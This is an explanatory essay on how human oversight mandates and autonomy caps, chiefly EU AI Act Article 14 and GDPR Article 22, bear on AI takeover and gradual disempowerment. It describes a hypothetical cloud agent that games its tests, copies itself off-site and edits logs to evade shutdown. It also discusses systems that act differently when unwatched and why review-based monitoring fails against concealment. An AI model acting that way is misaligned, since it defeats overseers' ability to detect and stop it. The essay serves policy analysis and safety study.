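# Human oversight rules and autonomy limits for AI agents as safeguards against takeover and disempowerment

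## The two risks and the case for limiting delegation

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as code, web browsers or accounts. As agents do more of this work, people decide fewer of the steps. Human oversight rules require someone to watch, approve or be able to stop what a system does, while autonomy limits forbid it to act beyond a certain level of independence. Some of these measures are statutes, contract terms or company policies, and others are only settings, such as one that makes an agent ask before it deletes a file. They were mostly designed to prevent everyday harms, such as accidents, unfair decisions and lost data.

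The same rules might also reduce two much larger risks. AI systems might seize control from people, or people might gradually lose their influence without a takeover. Delegating decisions to AI contributes to both risks, so limiting delegation could in principle lower both. Whether it does depends on how the two risks work and which decisions a given rule applies to.

### Takeover and disempowerment

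In a takeover, misaligned AI systems gain control against human wishes. Researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues goals or uses means that its developers and users did not intend. In a hypothetical case, a cloud-computing company puts an agent in charge of its servers. The agent behaved well in every test, partly because it could tell when it was being tested. Once deployed, it is authorized to open accounts, start machines and change the monitoring software. Training has left it with a goal that it can pursue better if nobody switches it off, so it copies itself onto machines outside the company and edits the logs that would show the copying. When an engineer notices and shuts down the original, the copies keep running.

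*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, uses the broader term "loss of control" for scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, according to the report, a system must be able to undermine human control, for example by evading oversight or copying itself. It must also have a propensity to do so, and people must deploy it where it has, or can gain, the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider it implausible, while others take seriously the possibility that it could lead to human extinction.

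Disempowerment can happen gradually, without a seizure of power, as people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture because AI does the work and makes the decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes what this could look like in government. Politicians still formally make the decisions, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, rely on them to write those laws, and ask them what existing law means. Crime and petty corruption fall, and public services improve. But the state gets more and more of its revenue from AI-driven business and less from citizens' work, and AI does much of the policing and administration, so the government loses little by ignoring its voters.

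The sketch rests on a claim about why economies and states serve people at all. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people influence these institutions in two ways. They do so openly, by voting, striking, boycotting or choosing what to buy, and they do so without trying, because the institutions cannot run without human labour and thought. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and because the buyer has a wage to spend. No one has to plan for that person's welfare. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. The closest example is a state funded by oil revenue, which depends less on its citizens' taxes and tends to be less responsive to them.

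If AI replaces human labour and thinking, both routes weaken. The losses also spread between the economy and politics, because economic power brings political influence and vice versa. In the extreme case, people could no longer command enough resources to meet their basic needs. All of this could happen without any misaligned AI, even if every system did just what its owner asked.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) drew a similar distinction between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by obscuring what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. In passive loss of control, people delegate decisions to AI systems and oversight lapses, either because the decisions are too opaque, complex or fast to check, or because people trust the systems and are not required to check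 them. Takeover is active loss of control that no human designed or told the system to bring about. Most research has focused on that case. Passive loss of control had received "particularly limited study" by early 2025, and the 2026 edition covers it mainly in a footnote, with some related material in a chapter on human autonomy.

Passive loss of control is a failure of oversight. Disempowerment overlaps with it but could happen even under excellent oversight, if the economy stopped needing most people's work and the few people overseeing AI agents answered to nobody else. A rule about oversight can therefore prevent passive loss of control and still leave much of the risk of disempowerment.

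*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that neither the AI literature nor other safety-critical industries offer a common definition of loss of control that people could act on. Even so, California's Senate Bill 53 already counts it among the critical safety incidents that developers must report, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists it as a systemic risk. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) collects several competing ways to classify loss of control. One distinguishes a quick, overt takeover from an accumulative loss, in which threats and vulnerabilities build up until some trigger ends human control. The two risks can overlap, because a society that has stopped checking its AI systems is easier to take over.

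### Delegation and the ways to limit it

Delegation means giving an AI system the authority to decide or act without a person deciding each time. How much to delegate is a choice, separate from how capable the system is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to operate without its user's involvement. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action therefore has low autonomy. The essay ranks agents in five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

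The last two roles roughly match two terms common in law and engineering. A human in the loop approves each action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches and can intervene. The difference matters most when the agent is fast, because requiring approval slows it to human speed, whereas a person who is only watching may not notice a bad transfer until the money has gone.

An oversight mandate requires that a person be able to monitor, correct or stop a system, or that a person review its decisions. It lets the system act as long as that oversight is in place. An autonomy cap forbids a system to act beyond a set level of independence, even with oversight. The strictest cap would rule out fully autonomous agents, which can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. Milder caps are also possible. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests that an outside body issue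 developers "autonomy certificates" stating how an agent behaves, and a cap could at least refer to such a certificate.

The essay also distinguishes autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency depends heavily on an agent's tools. An agent that can only call a calculator, and does so all day unsupervised, has high autonomy but low agency. So besides adding supervision, a cautious company can take away tools and permissions.

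The EU AI Act assigns the duty of oversight to either the provider, who places a system on the market, or the deployer, who uses it under its own authority. An oversight mandate also depends on the person carrying it out, and a familiar problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. In an experiment with 2,784 people that Bengio and colleagues cite, participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistaken suggestions when correcting them took extra effort.

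### The argument that one limit lowers both risks

Put as premises, the case runs like this:

1. Competition rewards those who delegate more to AI, so they will delegate more than they would otherwise choose to.
2. Delegation gives misaligned systems the access and authority that a takeover needs.
3. Delegation takes human judgement out of decisions and makes institutions less dependent on people, which is how disempowerment proceeds.
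4. So a limit on delegation lowers the risk of takeover and the risk of disempowerment together.

The claim about competition has the broadest support of the three premises, at least as an argument. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind firms that cede control, perhaps until they cannot compete, and they expect the same of states in defence and economic planning. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 also names competitive pressure as a reason why companies and governments may delegate more than they would like. Bengio and colleagues add that deployers may feel pressed to spend less on safeguards such as narrow permissions when those are costly or slow to build. This risk is structural, meaning that it comes from incentives and competition between actors and can arise without a faulty system or a malicious person. But these are forecasts,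 and nobody has measured how much oversight reduces competitiveness in a typical industry. The effect presumably varies a lot, since a hospital that keeps doctors in charge of diagnoses does not face the same pressure as a trading desk.

The competitive pressure that makes a limit on delegation worth having also makes it harder to keep when rivals don't limit theirs.

The case for limiting access rests on the third of Bengio and colleagues' conditions for loss of control, the deployment environment. They divide it into criticality (how important the systems the AI touches are), access (which channels and resources it can use) and permissions (what it is authorised to do). An agent with access to cloud infrastructure has chances to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. If loss of control requires all three conditions, removing the opportunity is enough to prevent it, even if nobody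 ever learns how to detect misaligned goals. This makes limiting access attractive, because detecting such goals is an unsolved problem and administrators can already look up and revoke permissions.

A rule about delegation governs only the authority that people grant. A capable enough system might gain more on its own, by exploiting a software flaw or persuading someone to hand over a password. Limits on delegation would restrain such a system only as well as the technical barriers behind them, so the problem looks more like one of security than of law.

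The premise about lost influence is harder to assess because delegation removes both people's judgement from particular decisions and the need for their work. A rule that a person must review an agent's decisions addresses the loss of judgement directly but does little to preserve the need for work. If one person reviews a thousand automated decisions, one job remains where there may have been fifty, and the tax base, the bargaining power of labour and the state's reliance on its citizens shrink almost as much as they would without the rule. A strict cap on autonomy would do more, since work that machines may not do alone still needs people. Kulveit and colleagues treat the need for people's work as the more important of the two sources of influence.

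Some critics doubt the gradual disempowerment scenario itself. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and objects that such accounts assume, explicitly or not, uninterrupted technological progress. The objection has some force, because if AI stalls before it can replace most human thinking, people keep their bargaining power and limits on delegation are unnecessary. But it weakens the forecast more than the case for limits, because a limit on delegation is a kind of insurance, and one can want insurance against an event that may never happen.

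### Remedies, and doubts about them

To prevent excessive AI influence, Kulveit and colleagues suggest rules that mandate human oversight for critical decisions, limit AI autonomy in specific domains, and restrict AI systems' ownership of assets or participation in markets. They also suggest progressive taxes on AI-generated revenue, partly to pay for human participation in important sectors, and cultural norms that favour human agency.

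They expect limits on delegation to serve "mostly as stopgaps" that buy time. Limits give up some of the value that AI could produce, and the more they give up, the stronger the incentive to get around them. Companies may delegate to AI even when this violates the spirit or letter of the law. Limits also need wide adoption, because if only some countries adopt them, the strongest economies may end up in the states whose people have the least influence.

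The paper also raises two problems that bear on oversight rules, though it does not direct them at such rules. AI labour may be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee, so even a sincere mandate could fail. Using one institution to check another can also shift the burden instead of removing it. The paper's examples are redistribution, which makes citizens dependent on the state, and regulation of AI-made culture, which lets the state decide what people may say. Policing delegation throughout the economy seems to have the same drawback, because it would give a large new power to governments, which are themselves under pressure to automate.

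"Gradual Disempowerment" also proposes work beyond limits on delegation. It calls for measures of how much influence people have lost, stronger means of steering, and basic research into how a whole society of humans and machines could stay aligned with what people want. The means of steering include faster and more representative democratic processes, AI delegates that speak for people's interests, and AI outputs that people can understand. The paper says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping disempowerment. On this view, a limit on delegation is one modest tool among several, and the question is how much it reduces each of the two risks.

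### What review buys: an illustrative calculation

Suppose a firm's agent takes N = 10,000 actions a month, such as paying invoices, answering customers, ordering stock and changing records. Each action is harmful with probability h = 1 in 10,000. A human reviews a share g of the actions and catches each harmful one among them with probability c. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them on a real system.

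The reviewer stops a harmful action only if it reaches her and she recognises it, which happens with probability gc. So any given action does harm with probability h(1 − gc) and passes without harm with probability 1 − h(1 − gc). For the whole month to pass without harm, that has to happen N times in a row. The chance that at least one harmful action gets through is therefore

1 − (1 − h(1 − gc))^N

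With these values, the agent produces one harmful action a month on average, so the average number that gets through each month is 1 − gc.

| Review | Share of actions a person sees | Average number of harmful actions that get through | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.00 | 63% |
| Every action, c = 0.8 | 100% | 0.20 | 18% |
| Every action, c = 0.2 | 100% | 0.80 | 55% |
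| One in twenty, at random, c = 0.8 | 5% | 0.96 | 62% |
| One in twenty, well chosen, c = 0.8 | 5% | 0.28 | 24% |

The formula changes slightly for the last row, where the firm picks actions for review by how dangerous they look (payments to new accounts, deletions, changes to access rights). It now uses the share of harmful actions that the reviewer sees, which can be far higher than the share of all actions the reviewer sees. The last row uses an assumed share of 90%.

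A reviewer who clicks through everything lowers the risk only from 63% to 55%. A careful reviewer who checks only a well-chosen twentieth of the actions does nearly as well as one who reads all 10,000. Even good review leaves an 18% risk, which would rise to 86% if the agent took 100,000 actions instead of 10,000. A reviewer who checked every one of the 10,000 actions would have to catch about 99% of the harmful ones to bring the risk below 1% a month.

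All of this assumes independence, meaning that each action is equally likely to be harmful regardless of what came before it or whether anyone is looking, and that a reviewer who misses one harmful action is no more or less likely to catch the next. This is crude but tolerable for a system that makes honest mistakes, but it underestimates the risk from a system that hides its aims. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* compares the problem to training a dog, which may respond to being scolded for jumping on the sofa by staying off only while its owner is at home. A system that had learned a similar lesson would do its harm where nobody reviews. If a firm reviews 90% of actions, chosen at random, with c = 0.8, the formula gives a risk of 24%. But if every harmful action falls in the unreviewed 10%, the risk is 63%, the same as with no reviewer.

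Concealment also makes the other inputs unreliable. Ten thousand harmless actions in a row would normally let an auditor say with 95% confidence that h is below about 3 in 10,000, but that inference fails if the system behaves differently during an audit. The reviewer's misses would tend to cluster, because a method of concealment that gets past her once will probably work again. A system could also gain its position gradually, through hundreds of steps that a sensible person would approve individually.

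### Few dangerous actions, many ordinary decisions

The chance of harm getting through is a rough proxy for takeover risk. Disempowerment requires a different measure, the share of decisions that human judgement shapes. This share is g × d, where g is the share of decisions that a person reviews, and d is the share of reviewed decisions in which the reviewer forms her own view and would change the outcome if she disagreed.

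If an agent takes 10,000 actions a month and a person reviews a well-chosen one in twenty, human judgement can shape at most 5% of the decisions. At least 9,500 go the way the agent decided, including which supplier gets the order, which complaint gets a refund and whose invoice waits. Reviewing every action may not help much, because a person screening for danger checks whether each action is harmful, not whether she or the firm would have chosen it. If she considers the merits of one action in fifty, human judgement shapes 2% of the decisions, though she may still catch four harmful actions in five.

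The argument that one limit lowers both risks is harder to defend here, because the risks arise from different kinds of actions. Takeover, at least in the cloud-company story, requires a few unusual steps, such as copying a model out or disabling a monitor. Reviewing or prohibiting those steps might reduce the risk considerably without slowing much work, because the other 9,500 actions can run at full speed. Disempowerment happens through ordinary decisions, most of them harmless and many of them better for having been automated. A rule meant to keep people in charge of those decisions would have to cover a large part of everything agents do. It would give up most of the savings that led people to buy the agent, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to evade the rule in that situation.

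One can object that some decisions matter more than others. Budgets, laws, dismissals and the use of force carry far more human influence than ten thousand stock orders, so a mandate confined to critical decisions could protect much of what matters while applying to few decisions. This seems right as far as it goes, and such a mandate is where oversight has its best chance of helping against disempowerment. But a politician who asks an AI system what to do about a critical decision, and then does it, meets any formal requirement to decide in person even though d is close to zero.

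Measuring d is difficult. Kulveit and colleagues propose to track the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarely make, and the amount of money these systems spend unsupervised. An accountant could count the spending, but it is much harder to establish that an AI system "primarily" made a decision when every decision has a person's signature under it. Kulveit and colleagues also leave open how to tell whether AI is usefully helping human judgement or displacing it. Reviewers' skills matter too, since a reviewer can only disagree usefully if she could have done the work. In one clinical study that Bengio and colleagues cite, doctors' ability to find tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it.

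The general argument is therefore of little help in judging a specific rule, which depends on three questions. The first is what the rule limits, which could be a few dangerous actions, a class of weighty decisions, or routine business. The second is whether the limit still holds if the reviewer is tired, the deadline is close, or the system behaves differently when unwatched. The third is who enforces the rule, and what power they have over a company or government that would gain by letting the system decide.

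## Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems that companies sell or use in the European Union. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act bans a few practices and places most of its demands on systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that must pass an outside safety assessment under existing EU law. A system is also high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice.

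Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Companies must comply from December 2027 for Annex III uses and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products, after the EU postponed both dates in 2026.

### What the article requires

Article 14 has five paragraphs in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces. Paragraph 1 requires developers to build a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use.

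Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from intended use or reasonably foreseeable misuse. Takeover and disempowerment are not listed, so the article covers them only where they also threaten someone's health, safety or rights. A takeover clearly would, but a slow loss of influence might not.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. More autonomy calls for more oversight, but the paragraph sets no upper limit on autonomy.

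Paragraph 4 is the most specific. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
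- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Providers can deliver some of these abilities more easily than others. They can build a stop button into the product, but to make overseers aware of automation bias they can only warn, train or test them. The system must also stop "in a safe state", so the provider has to plan what stopping means at each stage of the work. For example, an agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave half the records in the old format and half in the new.

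Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a wanted person out of a crowd by face recognition. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception could be large. Spain's supervisory agency for AI notes in a guide to Article 14 that biometric identification is common in government and security work, for example at borders (AESIA, 2025).

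### Who oversees, and who pays for a breach

Most of Article 14 binds the provider. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the provider's instructions when using and monitoring the system, and keep its automatic logs, normally for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

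The requirement of authority rules out a junior clerk who can see that a decision is wrong but needs a manager's permission to change it. But Article 26 doesn't specify how many systems one person may oversee, how long they have for each decision or how often they must check. It also expressly preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources.

Both providers and deployers can be fined. Article 16(a) requires providers to meet all the design requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14 (EdLaw, *Obligations of providers and deployers*). EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary of the consolidated text, puts the maximum fine for breaching most of these duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. National market surveillance authorities enforce these rules, and people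 affected by a system can complain to them.

The main weakness of these penalties is that violations are hard to prove. To fine a provider, an authority has to show that people could not "effectively" oversee the system, or that the provider left out a measure that was appropriate and proportionate. Both are much harder to show than a failure to keep logs.

### A power to intervene, without a duty to approve

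Article 14 requires that people be able to step in, but not that they approve or even look at each action, so a human on the loop is enough. Suppose a bank's system decides 10,000 loan applications a month while a trained employee watches a dashboard and can open any file, reverse any decision and stop the system. If she understands the system and the controls work, the bank may well comply even in a month when she reverses nothing.

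For biometric identification, however, the two-person check puts people in the loop, because the deployer may not act on a match until both people have confirmed it. Under a related rule in Article 26, police who run biometric searches on recorded material may not make a decision with adverse legal effects for a person based solely on the system's output.

Article 14 also sets no explicit cap on autonomy. The Act defines an AI system as one that can operate with "varying levels of autonomy", and Article 14 makes the required oversight depend on that level. A provider may sell a high-risk system that acts entirely on its own as long as people can oversee it effectively. A strict reading of "effectively" could make the article considerably more demanding than it looks.

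### An agent that hires and an agent that programs

An employer might buy an agent that reads job applicants' CVs, emails them questions, ranks them, rejects most of them and books interviews for the rest. Employment is an Annex III area. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's draft guidelines interpret this area broadly and treat the analysis and filtering of applications as one high-risk process where it may restrict access to jobs. Having a recruiter sign off on the results does not change the classification because, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, human involvement does not change a system's purpose.

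The provider of the hiring agent must therefore let a recruiter see why a candidate ranked low, restore someone the agent rejected, and halt the whole process. The employer must appoint a competent person to do this and tell applicants that it uses the system. If 100,000 people apply in a year and the agent rejects 90,000 of them, the recruiter must be able to reopen any of those rejections, but Article 14 doesn't require her to reopen any.

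She could do far more with a manageable amount of staff time. Spending two minutes on every application would take about 3,300 hours a year, or roughly two full-time jobs. Two minutes may not be enough to consider an application fairly, but applicants can wait a day for an answer, so speed is not the obstacle.

Article 14 usually doesn't apply to an agent that writes and runs software, because software development is not an Annex III area and most software is not a safety component. A company may give such an agent access to its code and cloud accounts to fix bugs, install packages, run tests and release new versions. With that access, it can do far more damage to a computer network than an agent that reads CVs.

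An AI agent can become high-risk depending on how its provider describes it. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system that the provider presents as broadly useful, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, counts as intended for those uses too, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not change this if the advertising promotes such uses. A coding agent could therefore fall under Article 14 if its provider sells it as an assistant for any office task, but not if the provider sells it strictly as a programming tool. The guidelines are not binding, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's commentary, still described them as a draft in September 2026.

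A customer can also bring an agent into the high-risk class by changing its intended purpose. For example, a company that uses a coding agent to rank job applicants takes on the provider's duties, including those under Article 14. This rule is sensible for hiring, but it doesn't address an agent that misuses its cloud access while staying within its intended purpose.

The classification depends on what a system is used for and takes little account of what it can access. By contrast, access and permissions are central to Bengio and colleagues' conditions for loss of control. A provider can keep its coding agent out of Article 14 by describing the agent more narrowly throughout its documents, without removing any of the agent's permissions.

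### Agents and the models inside them

The Act contains no special rules for agents. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a guidance page from the European Commission, explains that the Act's existing definitions already cover them. An agent typically combines a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks, with an interface, which makes it an AI system. The rules on general-purpose models and the rules on AI systems then both apply. Nobody may supply an agent that harmfully manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities. Transparency duties apply if an agent talks to people or generates content, and Article 14 applies if it is high-risk.

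A company's duties under Article 14 depend on a list of uses, so nobody can avoid the Act by arguing over whether a product is "really" an agent, a word that people use for very different things. The disadvantage is that the same list applies whether a system suggests an answer or carries out a thousand steps. The Commission calls its view of agents preliminary, and its AI Office may develop further strategies.

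Autonomy has a larger role in the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk, which broadly means that its capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU market or society. Under Annex XIII, the model's autonomy and its use of tools count towards that designation, and the Commission says they can be decisive. A developer that makes its model more autonomous may therefore take on new duties, even if no customer uses the model for a high-risk purpose.

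*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal analysis of the Act, describes the voluntary code of practice that spells out those duties. Providers who follow the code must assess four risks in every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. They must test the model as people will use it, including with tools and over sequences of actions. If they find a risk unacceptable, they must restrict or withhold the model's release, add safeguards and assess it again. In return, authorities presume that they comply with the Act. Providers of general-purpose models face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

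The duty to hold back a model is the closest the Act comes to limiting autonomy because of takeover risk. But it applies to the release of a whole model, and the provider makes the judgement, with input from outside evaluators. Gardhouse and colleagues also find little in the code about what to do once an agent is running. The code lists the ability to evade human oversight as a source of risk but does not prescribe oversight protocols or model-level emergency stops.

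### What the Act leaves out

Article 2 excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still covers civilian uses of products that armies also buy. The Act also covers ordinary policing, but an article on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, warns that national and public security are hard to tell apart and that the exception could add to legal uncertainty.

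The Act also excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a system or model on the market or into service. This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act. It is less clear how the Act treats a test that was meant to stay isolated but reached the outside world.

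The Act also excludes systems that their makers develop and use solely for scientific research. A laboratory that uses an agent to run its payroll has arguably put that agent into service, and the Act would then apply. If the laboratory builds an agent only for research on AI models, it can try to claim the research exclusion.

These are large gaps for takeover risk. Developers first learn what a new agent will do by testing it, so the exclusion covers a period when nobody knows whether the agent is misaligned. The code of practice partly closes the gap by making developers assess their most capable models before release. But an assessment doesn't replace a person who can watch the agent during the test and stop it, and Article 14 doesn't require such a person.

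### The missing standard and the Spanish guide

The word "effectively" in Article 14 is too vague for an engineer to build to. The EU usually resolves this kind of vagueness with a technical standard. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a product conforming to it meets the legal requirement it covers. No such standard exists yet for Article 14, and the draft has changed during its development.

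The original draft, prEN 18229-1, covered logging, transparency and human oversight, according to *prSRPS EN 18229*, an entry by Serbia's standards institute (ISS). The current version, *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), covers only logging. It went out for comment in May 2026 and has no harmonised status. It still matters for oversight because overseers and investigators need records. For example, where a possible harm is irreversible, the draft requires providers to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause.

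Human oversight now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. DIN, Germany's standards body, published it on 7 August 2026, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 October 2026 as the closing date for comments. Standards bodies may publish a draft without a further formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive, under exceptional measures of October 2025 described in the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The draft is mainly for organisations that place systems on the market or put them into service, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Employers and agencies that only use a system may find less in it about how to staff oversight.

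AESIA's non-binding guide offers more practical help in the meantime. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends a human in the loop who validates each action, even when there are many. It advises against a human on the loop, by which it means someone who corrects actions afterwards, because harm to a person's rights may be hard to undo. In one example, an insulin pump proposes a dose and a doctor must confirm or adjust it. In another, a system proposes how much aid a family should get and an official checks each proposal. Whatever the arrangement, someone must be able to switch the system off immediately.

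This goes well beyond the text of Article 14, and another national authority could accept a dashboard and a stop button for the same aid system. AESIA concedes that a person often cannot intervene in every action because there are too many.

The guide's most useful idea is a "forced error" mode. In a test environment, the system produces deliberately wrong outputs, such as an unsuitable dose of insulin, and the deployer records whether the overseer notices. Deployers could then estimate the probability that a reviewer catches a harmful action that reaches her, which they otherwise have to guess. The estimate would probably be too high, since people who know they are in a test look harder and may meet an error every few minutes instead of once a month. The guide also recommends recording both what the system proposed and what the person finally did. This would show how often overseers disagree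 with the system, although a low rate might mean either that the system is good or that overseers approve its proposals without thinking.

### Whether anyone can oversee a fast agent

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that people can exercise the abilities in paragraph 4 over agents in practice. Agents can act faster than people can follow, and their reasoning is often hard to understand. Several may also work together or start subagents. A trigger-based emergency shutdown works only if someone can specify the triggers in advance, which is difficult when an agent keeps meeting new situations. Restoring an earlier state requires a safe state to return to, and nobody can take back a confidential file once an agent has sent it to a stranger. Close oversight also costs money and removes much of the reason for buying an agent.

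An agent's provider has to help overseers interpret the agent's behaviour, but it often builds the agent on another company's model. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the information the Act requires model developers to disclose is not detailed enough for providers to do this.

The point about triggers is less damaging to Article 14 because it applies to automatic shutdowns, whereas the article requires a stop function that a person can use. An overseer can press a button for a reason nobody foresaw, but she has to notice the problem in time. If an agent does its damage in two seconds, she will fail whatever the interface, unless the agent waits for her or the provider limits what it can do in that time.

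A provider could use this difficulty as a defence, arguing that it did all that was proportionate for so fast a system. But paragraph 1 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, so an authority could conclude that if nobody can oversee an agent at full speed, its provider may not sell it in that form for a high-risk use. The provider would have to slow the agent down, make it pause before irreversible steps or take away some of its tools. On this reading, the article caps autonomy at a level that depends on the quality of the available oversight. The wording of paragraph 1 favours the authority, but the provider could rely on the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" in paragraph 4. No authority has had to decide, because the duties do not apply yet.

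Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that providers must specify oversight measures but that deployers need not carry them out, since Article 26 requires little beyond competent overseers, monitoring and suspension. This claim is more doubtful. AESIA says deployers must implement the measures, and the text gives some support to its view. Deployers must take technical and organisational steps to follow the instructions for use, and the clause on their freedom to organise resources refers to "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". On this reading, what deployers must do depends on what the provider writes in the instructions, which could tell them to review rejections or could specify very little to avoid putting customers off.

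The complaint that agents act too fast for human oversight is weakest for the uses Article 14 covers most clearly, such as decisions about jobs, school places and benefits, which can usually wait for a person. Power grids are also on the list of high-risk uses, as critical infrastructure, and decisions about them cannot wait. But many of the agents that act too fast for people to oversee write code or administer computer systems for ordinary businesses, and Article 14 mostly doesn't cover those.

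### Which risk the rules reduce

The oversight rules most relevant to takeover are monitoring for unexpected behaviour, the stop function, the logs and the duty to suspend a risky system. These help when an agent misbehaves visibly and stays where it is. In the story of the cloud-computing company, a stop button would have halted the original agent but not its copies. Article 14 also doesn't require the controls to be beyond the agent's reach, although an authority might derive that from the Act's separate cybersecurity requirement. The assessment of loss of control in general-purpose models probably protects more against takeover, because it applies whatever the customer's purpose and covers the ability to evade oversight before anyone gives the model network access.

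Article 14 is better suited to preventing disempowerment than takeover, at least in the decisions it covers. Annex III includes decisions about who gets a job, a school place or asylum, so it is a fair approximation to the critical decisions for which Kulveit and colleagues suggest mandatory oversight. Article 14 gives overseers the power to override the system, and Article 26 requires them to have competence and authority. Together, these rules keep someone in the organisation who is able to disagree with the system, which is necessary for human judgement to shape decisions. But the share of decisions that person examines can still fall close to zero. Only the two-person check for biometric matches fixes that share, at 100%, and having two people doesn't stop them from approving matches without proper scrutiny.

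The list also omits much of the power that Kulveit and colleagues worry about. It doesn't cover a minister who asks an AI system which bill to introduce, or a board that lets an AI system set its investment plan. None of these rules keeps institutions dependent on human work, so an employer can comply with all of them while replacing fifty recruiters with the hiring agent and two well-trained overseers.

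## Laws against decisions made by software alone

Article 14 of the EU AI Act lets a high-risk system make decisions by itself as long as people can oversee it and step in. Two other laws make certain decisions about individuals unlawful if software makes them alone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 to many kinds of decisions, including those about credit and jobs. California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, covers only dismissal and discipline at work, but it is more specific about what the human involved in the decision must do.

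Both laws resemble an autonomy cap, since software may not complete these decisions on its own. An obvious way around such a rule is to employ someone who signs whatever the software recommends, so how well the rule works depends heavily on what counts as a real review.

### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

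The word "right" might suggest that a person has to object first. The EU's highest court rejected that reading in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which a company can breach even if nobody invokes the right. There are three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
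- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. So a lender with valid consent could automatically reject 10,000 applications, and its staff would only have to look at those whose applicants complained.

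### A score that decides in practice

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and a broad outline of its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

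That argument would have made Article 22 easy to avoid. The bank could have pointed to an employee who formally refused the loan, and SCHUFA could have said that it had only supplied a number. The woman would also have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank generally didn't have the information and SCHUFA would have had no duty to give it.

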